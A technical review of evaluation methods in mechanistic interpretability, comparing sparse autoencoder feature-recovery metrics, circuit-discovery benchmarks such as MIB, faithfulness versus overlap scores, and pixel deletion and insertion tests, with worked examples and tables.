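Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use one-to-one pairing for their main measure of direction. With L latents of direction w and N planted directions d, all of length 1, the score is:

$$\text{mean matched similarity} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{\text{pairs } (i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) shares its abbreviation with the unrelated Matthews correlation coefficient. Because it uses absolute values, a latent that points directly opposite a planted feature counts as a perfect match. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations, so such a latent would subtract the feature instead of adding it.

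Other researchers calculate an MCC from the correlation between learned and true values. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows a further weakness in this version, which is that the score changes with the correlation between the true factors even if the learned mixture stays the same. For example, a latent equal to one factor plus half of another has a correlation of 0.89 with the first factor if the two are independent, and 0.99 if they have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The cosine between fixed directions doesn't depend on how often features occur together.

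Two other scores use best-match pairing. *Uniqueness* is the number of different planted directions among the latents' best matches, divided by the number of latents. In the example, it is 2/3. The *F1 of firing* is the timing score introduced earlier, averaged over all latents. Latents A and B could both get an F1 of 1, so only uniqueness would show that one of them is redundant.

Dividing by the smaller of L and N greatly changes scores on the standard test, which has 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow dictionary because they assume that a language model has more features than any autoencoder has latents. The autoencoder can give at most a quarter of the planted features their own latent, but it can still score 1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built such a dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent planted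 directions and called it a perfect oracle. Dividing by 16,384 would have given it a score of 0.25.

If an autoencoder has more latents than there are planted features, the score divides by the number of planted features and leaves out the surplus latents. It behaves like precision for narrow dictionaries and recall for wide ones, so it can't fairly compare dictionaries of different widths. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the share of all planted features that have a latent with cosine similarity above a fixed threshold.

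### How well random directions match

Two random directions in a space of D dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. The best match among thousands of random directions is much higher. If F(x) is the probability that the cosine of one random pair has an absolute value below x, the probability that N independent ones all do is F(x) to the power N. The median best match m therefore satisfies:

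$$F(m)^N = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{roughly } m \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the exact distribution: the squared cosine follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. It leads to these values:

| Dimensions | Directions to choose from | Standard deviation of one cosine | Median best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,200 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 16,384 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
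| 768 | 3,200 | 0.036 | 0.13 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | 0.15 |

The chance level depends far more on the number of dimensions than on the number of directions. (The paper's shortcut, √(ln N / D), lacks the factor of 2 and gives 0.11 for the last row, although the paper correctly reports about 0.15 from the exact formula.) An average best match of 0.40 is barely above chance in 100 dimensions but well above it in 768. The correction for chance used earlier for IoU reduces it to 0.06 in 100 dimensions and 0.29 in 768. A count of matches above 0.8 needs no correction, because random directions practically never reach that value in either space.

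The chance level also shows how much the direction of matching matters. Suppose one dictionary of 4,096 latents copies 4,096 of the 16,384 planted directions exactly. In a second dictionary of the same size, each latent is an equal mixture of four planted directions, and together the latents cover all 16,384. Because directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles, each mixture has a cosine of about 0.5 with each of its four parts.

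| Dictionary | Mean matched similarity | Average best match over all planted features |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a quarter of the features | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Mixtures of four features each | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first dictionary, the 12,288 missing features still get a best match of about 0.14 by chance. The average over planted features is higher for the dictionary of mixtures, although none of its latents represents a single feature.

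### Good reconstruction, few features recovered

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activity and often judge them by *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activity that the reconstruction captures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reconstruction means the autoencoder has found the right features. They planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. They gave the autoencoders exactly 3,200 latents and the right number of active latents per sample, and counted a planted feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

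When all features were equally frequent, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 planted features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only three features. The fourth architecture, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active in every sample, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

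The chance level helps explain how a large enough dictionary can reconstruct activity fairly well from the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best positive match to a given activation has a cosine of about 0.34, so it accounts for 0.34², or 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each of 20 steps removed 12% of the remaining squared length, they would remove about 90% in total.

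Matching pursuit autoencoders choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these autoencoders had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on matching the planted features' directions and firing. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions raised the autoencoders' explained variance but lowered their recovery of the planted features.

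In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more frequent than others, with probabilities spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 0.000003 to 0.06. Explained variance was 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three architectures recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These results look worse when every feature counts equally than when features are weighted by how often they are active. With this spread of probabilities, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. A frequency-weighted score could therefore be close to 1 for TopK. The weighted score is more relevant for summarizing typical activity, while the unweighted score is better for finding rare but dangerous behavior, because a feature active once in 100,000 samples hardly affects the weighted score.

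The two groups also disagree about an architecture called Matryoshka, which trains each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activity on its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it had the best mean matched similarity and F1 on their benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four architectures on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last, with an average best match of 0.31 at 20 active latents and 0.38 at 100. TopK came first, with 0.64 and 0.83.

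The scores are based on different ways of pairing directions and may come from dictionaries of different widths. With 4,096 latents, the average best match over all 16,384 planted features can't go much above 0.5, so TopK's 0.83 must come from a wider dictionary or from averaging over latents instead of planted features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also caution in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that recovery figures from different generators, widths and matching rules don't measure the same rate.

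### Direction and firing peak at different settings

A latent can have exactly the right direction and still be active on the wrong samples. Suppose a planted feature is active in 1% of samples, and its latent is active in all of those and in another 1% of samples. The cosine between their directions can be 1, but precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

The choice of metric can change which L0, the number of latents active at once, looks best. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. As L0 increased, mean matched similarity, which compares directions, rose slightly or leveled off. F1, which compares firing, fell steadily for four architectures, and for Matryoshka it peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. A researcher who tunes L0 by matched similarity would therefore choose a higher value than one who tunes it by F1.

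The planted data have 34 active features per sample on average. A dictionary of 4,096 latents doesn't have room for all the planted features, so its ideal L0 is below 34. This may partly explain why F1 peaks so low.

The two scores can also move in opposite directions when the data change. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more from sample to sample, mean matched similarity improved and F1 fell for every architecture. They suggest that strong activations make a direction easier to learn, and that weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

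Neither kind of score is enough alone. As a control, Chanin shuffled the directions among the latents but left their activity unchanged. The set of directions stays the same, so mean matched similarity can't detect the shuffle. F1 with SynthSAEBench's pairing can, because it compares each latent with the feature that its new direction resembles. If the evaluator instead paired latents by their activity, F1 would miss the shuffle too. A latent should count as correct only if its direction and its activity match the same planted feature.

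Such mismatches also occur without deliberate shuffling. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which 22 features each had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.90. For two of them, the latent never activated when the feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary this happened for up to 17.

### Which benchmark scores track planted quality

On real language models no one knows the true features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Chanin tested three of these from the widely used suite SAEBench by recreating them with planted features:

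- *Sparse probing* trains a simple classifier on a few latents and checks whether it can detect a concept.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* removes the latents most important for one concept and checks whether detection of that concept suffers more than detection of related ones.
- *Spurious correlation removal* trains a classifier that confuses two concepts, then checks whether removing the latents for the unwanted one reduces the confusion.

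Chanin ranked the 35 autoencoders by each score and calculated how well each ranking agreed with their planted quality. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means better autoencoders tend to score lower.

| Benchmark score | Latents used or removed | Correlation with mean matched similarity | Correlation with F1 of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
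| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, but its accuracy on single features can't distinguish good autoencoders from better ones. That accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every autoencoder, while their mean matched similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The combinations in the table join features that the dictionary had room for with features that it didn't.

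Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents removed, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Every concept in the test was among the 4,096 the oracle contains, so its missing features can't explain the low ranking. Chanin recommends abandoning both this score and targeted probe perturbation.

The correlations may partly reflect differences in L0, which varied across the 35 autoencoders. Any benchmark score that simply rises with L0 would tend to correlate positively with mean matched similarity and negatively with F1, as sparse probing on single features does. Comparing autoencoders at the same L0 would show how much of the agreement reflects quality.

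Sparse probing and automated interpretability also provide no evidence that an autoencoder's directions are right, because both scores use only the latents' activity. Automated interpretability measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description of the latent. In the shuffled control, on an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, shuffling the directions changed the sparse probing score only from 0.858 to 0.857 and left the automated interpretability score at 0.790.

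These scores also have high chance levels. An autoencoder with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.744 for sparse probing and 0.694 for interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same language model but kept every direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. For BatchTopK, interpretability was 0.88, compared with 0.90 after normal training. Shi and colleagues point out that the other parts of these autoencoders still learned, so the result limits what can be inferred about directions from the scores but doesn't show that training achieved nothing.

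### Split and merged features

In image segmentation, over-segmentation divides one cell into several pieces, and under-segmentation outlines several cells as one. Autoencoders make similar errors when they split one planted feature across several latents or merge several planted features into one latent.

Lee and colleagues worked out when each happens for concepts that have one direction in images and another in text. With enough latents and very sparse activity, reconstruction is best when each direction gets its own latent, which splits every concept in two. With too few latents, some directions have to share, and those at a small angle to each other tend to do so even if they belong to different concepts.

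The table shows how four such errors affect the scores of a single latent. The merged features are at right angles, equally frequent and never active together. The last row is an example of *feature absorption*, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Here the "dog" latent does not fire on golden retrievers, which make up a fifth of the dogs.

| Error | Cosine | Precision of firing | Recall of firing | F1 |
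|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One feature split into two equal halves | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Two features merged | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Dog" without golden retrievers | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |

Matching features by when they fire closely resembles segmentation, with samples in place of pixels. A split latent fires on only some of the right samples, much as a fragment covers only part of a cell, and a merged latent fires on too many.

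In cell segmentation, separate pieces of a cell have to share its pixels, so at most one can have an IoU above 0.5 with the whole cell. But any number of latents can match a planted direction perfectly, so a cosine cutoff doesn't prevent duplicates. The evaluator also needs to require one-to-one pairing or uniqueness.

An outline that merges two cells contains both of them, but a latent that merges two features points somewhere between them and matches neither exactly. If the planted directions have a cosine of ρ, a latent halfway between them has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each. Lee and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.49, which gives 0.86. A rule that counts any match above 0.8 would record both features as recovered, although the latent doesn't distinguish between them. One-to-one pairing would count only one as recovered.

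Whether two latents count as a split depends on whether the reference lists concepts or directions. Separate latents for pictures of dogs and the word "dog" look like an error if the reference lists "dog" as one concept, but both are correct if it lists directions. The experimenter has to choose between the two before grading, as with nodes and edges in a circuit.

### Do planted features resemble real ones?

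Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the main objection to these tests. They model every feature as a direction and use simplified patterns of correlation and hierarchy. No one knows the right number of features or how much they should overlap, and real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

They reply that the benchmark is only a lower-bound test. When an autoencoder fails on data built to suit it, its developers can't attribute the failure to the language model storing features in some other way. The benchmark also reproduces several findings from real models, including the gap between autoencoders and supervised classifiers. The best autoencoder had an F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained directly on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97.

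This reply is convincing only if the synthetic data are at least as easy as real activity, and they may be harder in one respect, which is how crowded the feature directions are. In SynthSAEBench, a planted direction typically has a cosine of 0.15 with its closest neighbor. SynthSAEBench calculates that even ten trillion features would be less crowded than that in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions, and considers its benchmark comparable to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues use a 100-dimensional test that is far more crowded, with a typical closest-neighbor cosine of about 0.36. They argue that a more realistic setting would only be more difficult, which is plausible for correlated features but not for crowding.

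Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real activity either. TopK recovered nearly every feature in the simplest synthetic test, but on real activity it again scored close to versions with frozen random parts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified setup.

The details of the synthetic data can change which benchmark scores look valid. When Chanin varied how often features were active and how much their strength varied, the correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and mean matched similarity ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so the individual correlations are rough. Experimenters should still repeat a comparison at several settings of frequency, strength and crowding, and trust a ranking of autoencoders only if it holds across them.

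## When overlap scores and behavioral tests disagree

Unlike overlap scores, behavioral tests need only the network, not a reference. The researcher keeps the parts the tool named, disrupts the rest, and checks whether the output stays the same. Researchers can use both methods on a planted network, and the same tool can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behavior when everything outside the circuit is ablated. On indirect object identification, researchers usually measure behavior by the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score that a language model gives a possible next word, and the difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. If m(C) is the value with only circuit C intact, m(N) the value for the full network and m(∅) the value with everything ablated, then:

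$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* reports a logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 Small on normal prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones, in which a third name hides the answer. A circuit that reaches 3.00 therefore has a faithfulness of (3.00 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = 0.79. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the network that suppress the correct answer.

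Faithfulness and overlap can disagree in either direction. In the table, a network has 10,000 edges, of which 20 are planted.

| Tool's answer | Dice | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A 20-edge chain with one link missing | 0.97 | 0 |
| One of two 10-edge mechanisms, each enough on its own | 0.67 | 1 |
| The whole network | 0.004 | 1 |

### The case against relying on overlap

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* argues that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. Earlier work had found that edge attribution patching (EAP) recovers most of the components in hand-made circuits. But on indirect object identification, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-made circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 0.51.

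In another of the paper's tasks, the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was far less faithful. Overlap scores count every edge equally, and the paper suggests that EAP had missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP layer.

The paper also took a small, faithful circuit for each of nine tasks and ran it on the other eight. The overlap between two tasks' circuits correlated strongly with how well each circuit worked on the other's task (0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges). But the correlation comes in large part from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital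 task, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. IoU is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference. Recall can, but in the paper's tests recall overestimated the similarity of other pairs.

These results show that moderate overlap predicts behavior poorly. The zero for indirect object identification is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because that task's overlap criterion counts nodes rather than edges and its hand-made reference omits the MLP layers. A circuit could therefore match the list of heads almost perfectly and still lack connections the model needs. A planted reference would include those connections, but missing one would lower Dice only slightly.

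The paper also concedes that faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is complete, because many different circuits can reach the same score. Overlap with a trustworthy reference does test completeness.

### What circuit-model distance rewards

A tool that ranks edges can produce a circuit of any size, so Mueller and colleagues average faithfulness over sizes in their benchmark, MIB. They build ten circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and plot faithfulness against the share of edges kept, k. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1:

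$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The best CMD is zero. A second score, the *circuit performance ratio* (CPR), is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CPR rewards finding the parts that help the model do the task, while CMD rewards reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes.

The ten sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Mueller and colleagues join the points with straight lines, so each size counts in proportion to the gap between its neighbors. The circuit with half of all edges gets 40% of the weight, while the four circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together get 1.4%. Random rankings scored a CMD of 0.75 on GPT-2, which is the score this weighting gives to circuits that reproduce none of the model's behavior up to 50% of the edges and all of it at 100%.

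A CMD close to zero is weak evidence about small circuits. If a tool's circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges and worked perfectly with 2% or more, its CMD would be 0.014. In GPT-2 Small, 1% is about 325 edges, which is more than the hand-made circuit for the greater-than task contains. AUROC has a similar weakness, since most of its area also comes from circuits too large to study by hand.

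### Reading MIB's table

Mueller and colleagues also graded the tools by edge AUROC on the indirect object identification circuit they planted in a six-layer transformer. The table lists those scores next to the CMD for the same task on two ordinary language models. UGS learns which edges it can remove, and information flow routes (IFR) compares the outputs and inputs of components without ablating anything.

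| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

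Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC, below the random baseline. EAP with mean ablation has a better AUROC than EAP with counterfactual ablation (which takes its replacement values from a contrasting prompt) but a much worse CMD. IFR ties with one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but does much worse on both language models.

Much of the apparent conflict between overlap and behavioral scores could be a difference between the networks they were measured on. Across the ten methods that have scores in all three columns, including two that select individual neurons, the rank correlation between AUROC on the planted network and CMD on GPT-2 is −0.03 (counting a low CMD as good), but with CMD on Qwen-2.5 it is 0.65. The two CMD columns have a correlation of only 0.47 with each other, so AUROC on the planted network predicted the Qwen-2.5 ranking better than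 CMD on GPT-2 did. Ten methods are too few to give precise correlations. Computing CMD on the planted network would show how much of the conflict comes from the difference between models.

Mueller and colleagues give two reasons why exact patching sometimes does poorly. It is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Neither reason explains an AUROC of 0.28, which is well below chance and means the planted edges tend to rank below the others. Noise would pull the AUROC toward 0.5, the chance level.

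The sign of the scores may be responsible. An edge's estimated effect can be positive or negative, because ablating it can lower or raise the logit difference. When building circuits, Mueller and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of the effect for CMD and by the signed value for CPR. If the AUROC also uses a signed ranking, planted edges with strong negative effects rank at the bottom, below edges with no effect. The AUROC would be exactly 0.28 if 72% of the planted edges had strong negative effects, the rest had positive effects, and all unplanted edges had none.

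If a ranking has an AUROC of 0.28, reversing it gives an AUROC of 0.72. That is almost the same as the 0.73 for EAP with counterfactual ablation, which estimates the same effects. A difference in sign convention between the two methods would produce this pattern, though the match could be a coincidence. Anyone with the edge scores could check by ranking them by absolute value.

The disagreement over the two versions of EAP is easier to explain. Mueller and colleagues always use counterfactual ablation to compute CMD, which puts the version that searched with mean ablation at a disadvantage, as they expected. The size of the disadvantage depends on the model. On GPT-2, CMD is 0.29 for the mean-ablation version and 0.03 for the counterfactual version, but on Qwen-2.5 the values are 0.18 and 0.15. The mean-ablation version's AUROC is 0.05 higher, but that gap comes from a single planted network.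 If that network had 20 planted edges, moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUROC by 0.05.

### The 2025 competition

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team combined the scores of several existing tools. Another discarded edges whose effect changed sign when it resampled the training data. It then filled part of the circuit with the edges that had the most positive effects and the rest with those that had the largest effects of either sign. The third scored whole paths from input to output.

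None of the entries has a score on the planted circuit, so the competition doesn't show whether better behavioral scores came with better overlap. It does show that behavioral scores disagree. The team that filtered by sign had especially strong CMD scores, while a combination of four tools had the strongest CPR. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

Results also varied between models. On the same task, the path-scoring method had a CMD of 0.02 with GPT-2 and 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, much like exact edge patching. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the sign-filtering method scored 0.45 and plain EAP scored 0.09.

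The best entries improved the CMD on GPT-2 from 0.03 to 0.02. Because of how CMD weights circuit sizes, an entry could achieve that gain just by raising faithfulness from 0.975 to 1 in the circuit with half of all edges. That change would matter little to someone looking for a short list of edges.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

Behavioral tests for heatmaps follow the same logic. A *deletion* test removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's output falls. An *insertion* test starts with a blank image, adds pixels in the same order and records how quickly the output rises. *Sensitivity-N* removes random groups of N pixels and checks whether the total attribution of each group matches the change in output.

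All three must replace the removed pixels with something. If the network has never seen images altered this way, its output may change because the image is strange rather than because the removed pixels mattered. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the size of this effect in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used.

Their main network names the color that covers the most pixels in an image with several colored patches on a plain background. Its first layers detect each color. For a pixel with red, green and blue values r, g and b, the detector computes:

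$$C(r,g,b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Each I is 1 if its value matches the target color and 0 otherwise, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 only when all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels of each color. Every pixel in a patch changes its color's count by the same amount, so the reference includes every patch pixel with equal weight. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights.

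In this basic form, the network ignores any color it wasn't built for. Zhang and colleagues therefore made a second version with extra channels that respond to every unfamiliar color and feed into the count through random connections. This imitates a trained network's unpredictable reaction to unfamiliar images. They then ranked attribution methods by each behavioral test and by a soft F1 against the reference, and compared the rankings:

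| Rank correlation with F1 | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the simulated reaction to unfamiliar colors | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without it | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When unfamiliar colors disrupted the network, the insertion ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. But the size of the drop depends on how strongly the random connections disturb the count, and the designers chose that strength. The 0.02 therefore doesn't estimate how well insertion performs on an ordinary trained network.

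The second row is harder to dismiss because insertion agrees only moderately with F1 even though the network there behaves predictably. Part of the gap may come from F1, because its soft version depends on how bright each pixel is relative to the brightest one, whereas insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels. For example, a heatmap might give one pixel of a 1,024-pixel patch a value of 1, the other patch pixels 0.1 and everything else 0. It ranks every patch pixel above the background, but its soft recall is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.18. An order-based overlap score, such as rank accuracy, would have been a fairer comparison for insertion and deletion.

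The choice of replacement color affects tools as well as tests. In the same network, integrated gradients scored below the paper's pass mark, an F1 of 0.5, with a black baseline, but passed with one that matched the dark gray background. A deletion test that also replaces deleted pixels with black could give a heatmap a higher score for the same mistake.

### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

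In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) direct the criticism at faithfulness. They test whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the better faithfulness score. This score is the KL divergence between the circuit's output distribution and the full model's, computed on 100 prompts. They judge which circuit is better by how often each gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts or, for the greater-than task, how often each completes the year range validly. This second measure always uses resample ablation, even when they vary the ablation used for faithfulness.

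The study ran four circuit-finding tools 30 times each on 14 tasks. The table covers the four tasks with hand-made circuits, in GPT-2 Small and a smaller language model. It shows how often, in pairs of circuits from the same tool, the circuit that gave worse answers scored higher on faithfulness.

| Tool | Wrong choice, resample ablation | Average loss when wrong | Wrong choice, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
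| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

The losses under resample ablation are small. Each prompt runs with three different sources of replacement values, so a task with one answer per prompt has 300 answers, and a loss of one to two points means that three to six answers changed. Another set of prompts could reverse the order of many pairs, so the first column mixes real failures with near ties. KL divergence also covers the whole output distribution, so a circuit can reasonably score better on it while getting slightly fewer top answers right.

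The larger failures occur when the faithfulness test and the yardstick use different ablations. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping edges in the hand-made ones. On the greater-than task, choosing the more faithful circuit was wrong in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation, with an average loss of 25.5 points. The yardstick uses resample ablation, so the zero-ablation result shows that a circuit that survives one kind of ablation may not survive another.

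Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to ablating everything around a circuit, which alters the signals that reach it. For 100 wrong choices that persisted on new prompts, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed the preference in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough. Their search tried up to 50 random selections of signals per pair, so the 96 reversals would be easier to interpret alongside a count of how often the same search reverses correct choices.

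None of this shows that overlap is the better measure, because the reference standard is itself a behavioral test. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism. Their results mean that a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another, and that a large lead under one ablation needs checking under a second.

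The swapped circuits provide some evidence about overlap, though Geng and colleagues built them for another purpose. Each has as many edges as the hand-made circuit, so its Dice score is 1 minus the share of edges replaced. The last two columns show the yardstick, averaged over 30 circuits per row (the first row is the hand-made circuit).

| Edges replaced | Dice | Indirect object identification | Greater-than |
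|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 87.0% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 47.7% | 53.7% |

When edits are random, overlap predicts average behavior well, and even a Dice score of 0.80 goes with a large behavioral loss. But tools' errors aren't random. Tools are designed to find edges that matter, so the edges they miss are more likely to be dispensable. EAP-IG's circuits for indirect object identification gave the same answer as the model 98.1% of the time on average, which would correspond to a Dice score above 0.95 in this table. Their actual overlap with the hand-made circuit could be far lower.

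Matching the reference isn't always desirable either. On the docstring task, the hand-made circuit gave the model's answer only 34% of the time. ACDC's circuits averaged 36% and those from subnetwork probing averaged 37%, so differing from the reference can lower a circuit's overlap score even when the circuit reproduces the model's behavior better.

### Which edges are running during the test

A tool can also score well on a behavioral test because of edges it never returned. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare two ways of running a circuit. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the circuit's edges. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. On their copying task, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

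An overlap score and a source-level test can disagree widely even when both are correct, because they can grade circuits of very different sizes. Suppose a network has 100 components with 100 outgoing edges each, and a tool returns one edge from each of 60 components. The overlap score grades those 60 edges, but a source-level test runs all 6,000 edges leaving the 60 components. High faithfulness would then describe a circuit 100 times as large as the one the tool returned. MIB avoids this mismatch for tools that select nodes by counting each node as all its outgoing edges.

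The same issue affects planted references. Gupta and colleagues specify each InterpBench circuit by the components it uses. Geng and colleagues converted these circuits for an edge-level test and found that running only the listed edges could leave out part of the computation, so they added every outgoing connection of each listed component. This expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. A tool that returned exactly the original 30 edges would have an IoU of 1 with the first version and 0.05 with the second, but only the second version is certain to run as the planted circuit does.

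Edge-level tests at small sizes can also reverse a CMD ranking. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC, a few percent of the network in their larger models. In the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. They suggest that ranking edges one by one can select pieces that don't connect. Yet EAP-IG was the best method on average in MIB. The models and tasks differ, but such a failure would barely affect CMD, because it gives small circuits so little weight.

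Their repeated searches also show how much overlap to expect between two good circuits. Circuits from two ACDC runs with tokens of the same frequency had an average IoU of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. In every model but the smallest, each circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. If two runs of the same tool have an average IoU of 0.39, then an IoU of 0.39 with another valid circuit is no reason to think the tool found a different mechanism.

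### A worked reading

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduces the CircuitKIT library. The lists of heads from its three best-matching algorithms had an IoU of 0.43 to 0.50 with the hand-made list for indirect object identification. If running only the heads on one of the algorithms' lists completely restored the model's behavior, that list would have a perfect behavioral score and an overlap score that looks mediocre.

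The first step is to compare the overlap with chance. The published recalls of 0.60 to 0.67 and the IoUs are both consistent with a reference list of 15 heads, if each algorithm found nine or ten of them and added six or five others. (The full hand-made circuit has 26 heads, which doesn't reproduce these figures.) Two random lists of 15 from GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would share 1.6 heads on average, for an IoU of about 0.06. The observed IoUs are about eight times that, and a random list would contain nine or more of the 15 reference heads less than once in a million tries, so the overlap is clearly not due to chance.

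The behavioral score needs a baseline too. If the test leaves all the MLP layers running, many other lists of 15 heads may restore much of the behavior. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their circuits with 100 random sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Without such a comparison, we can't tell how much of a perfect recovery is due to the tool.

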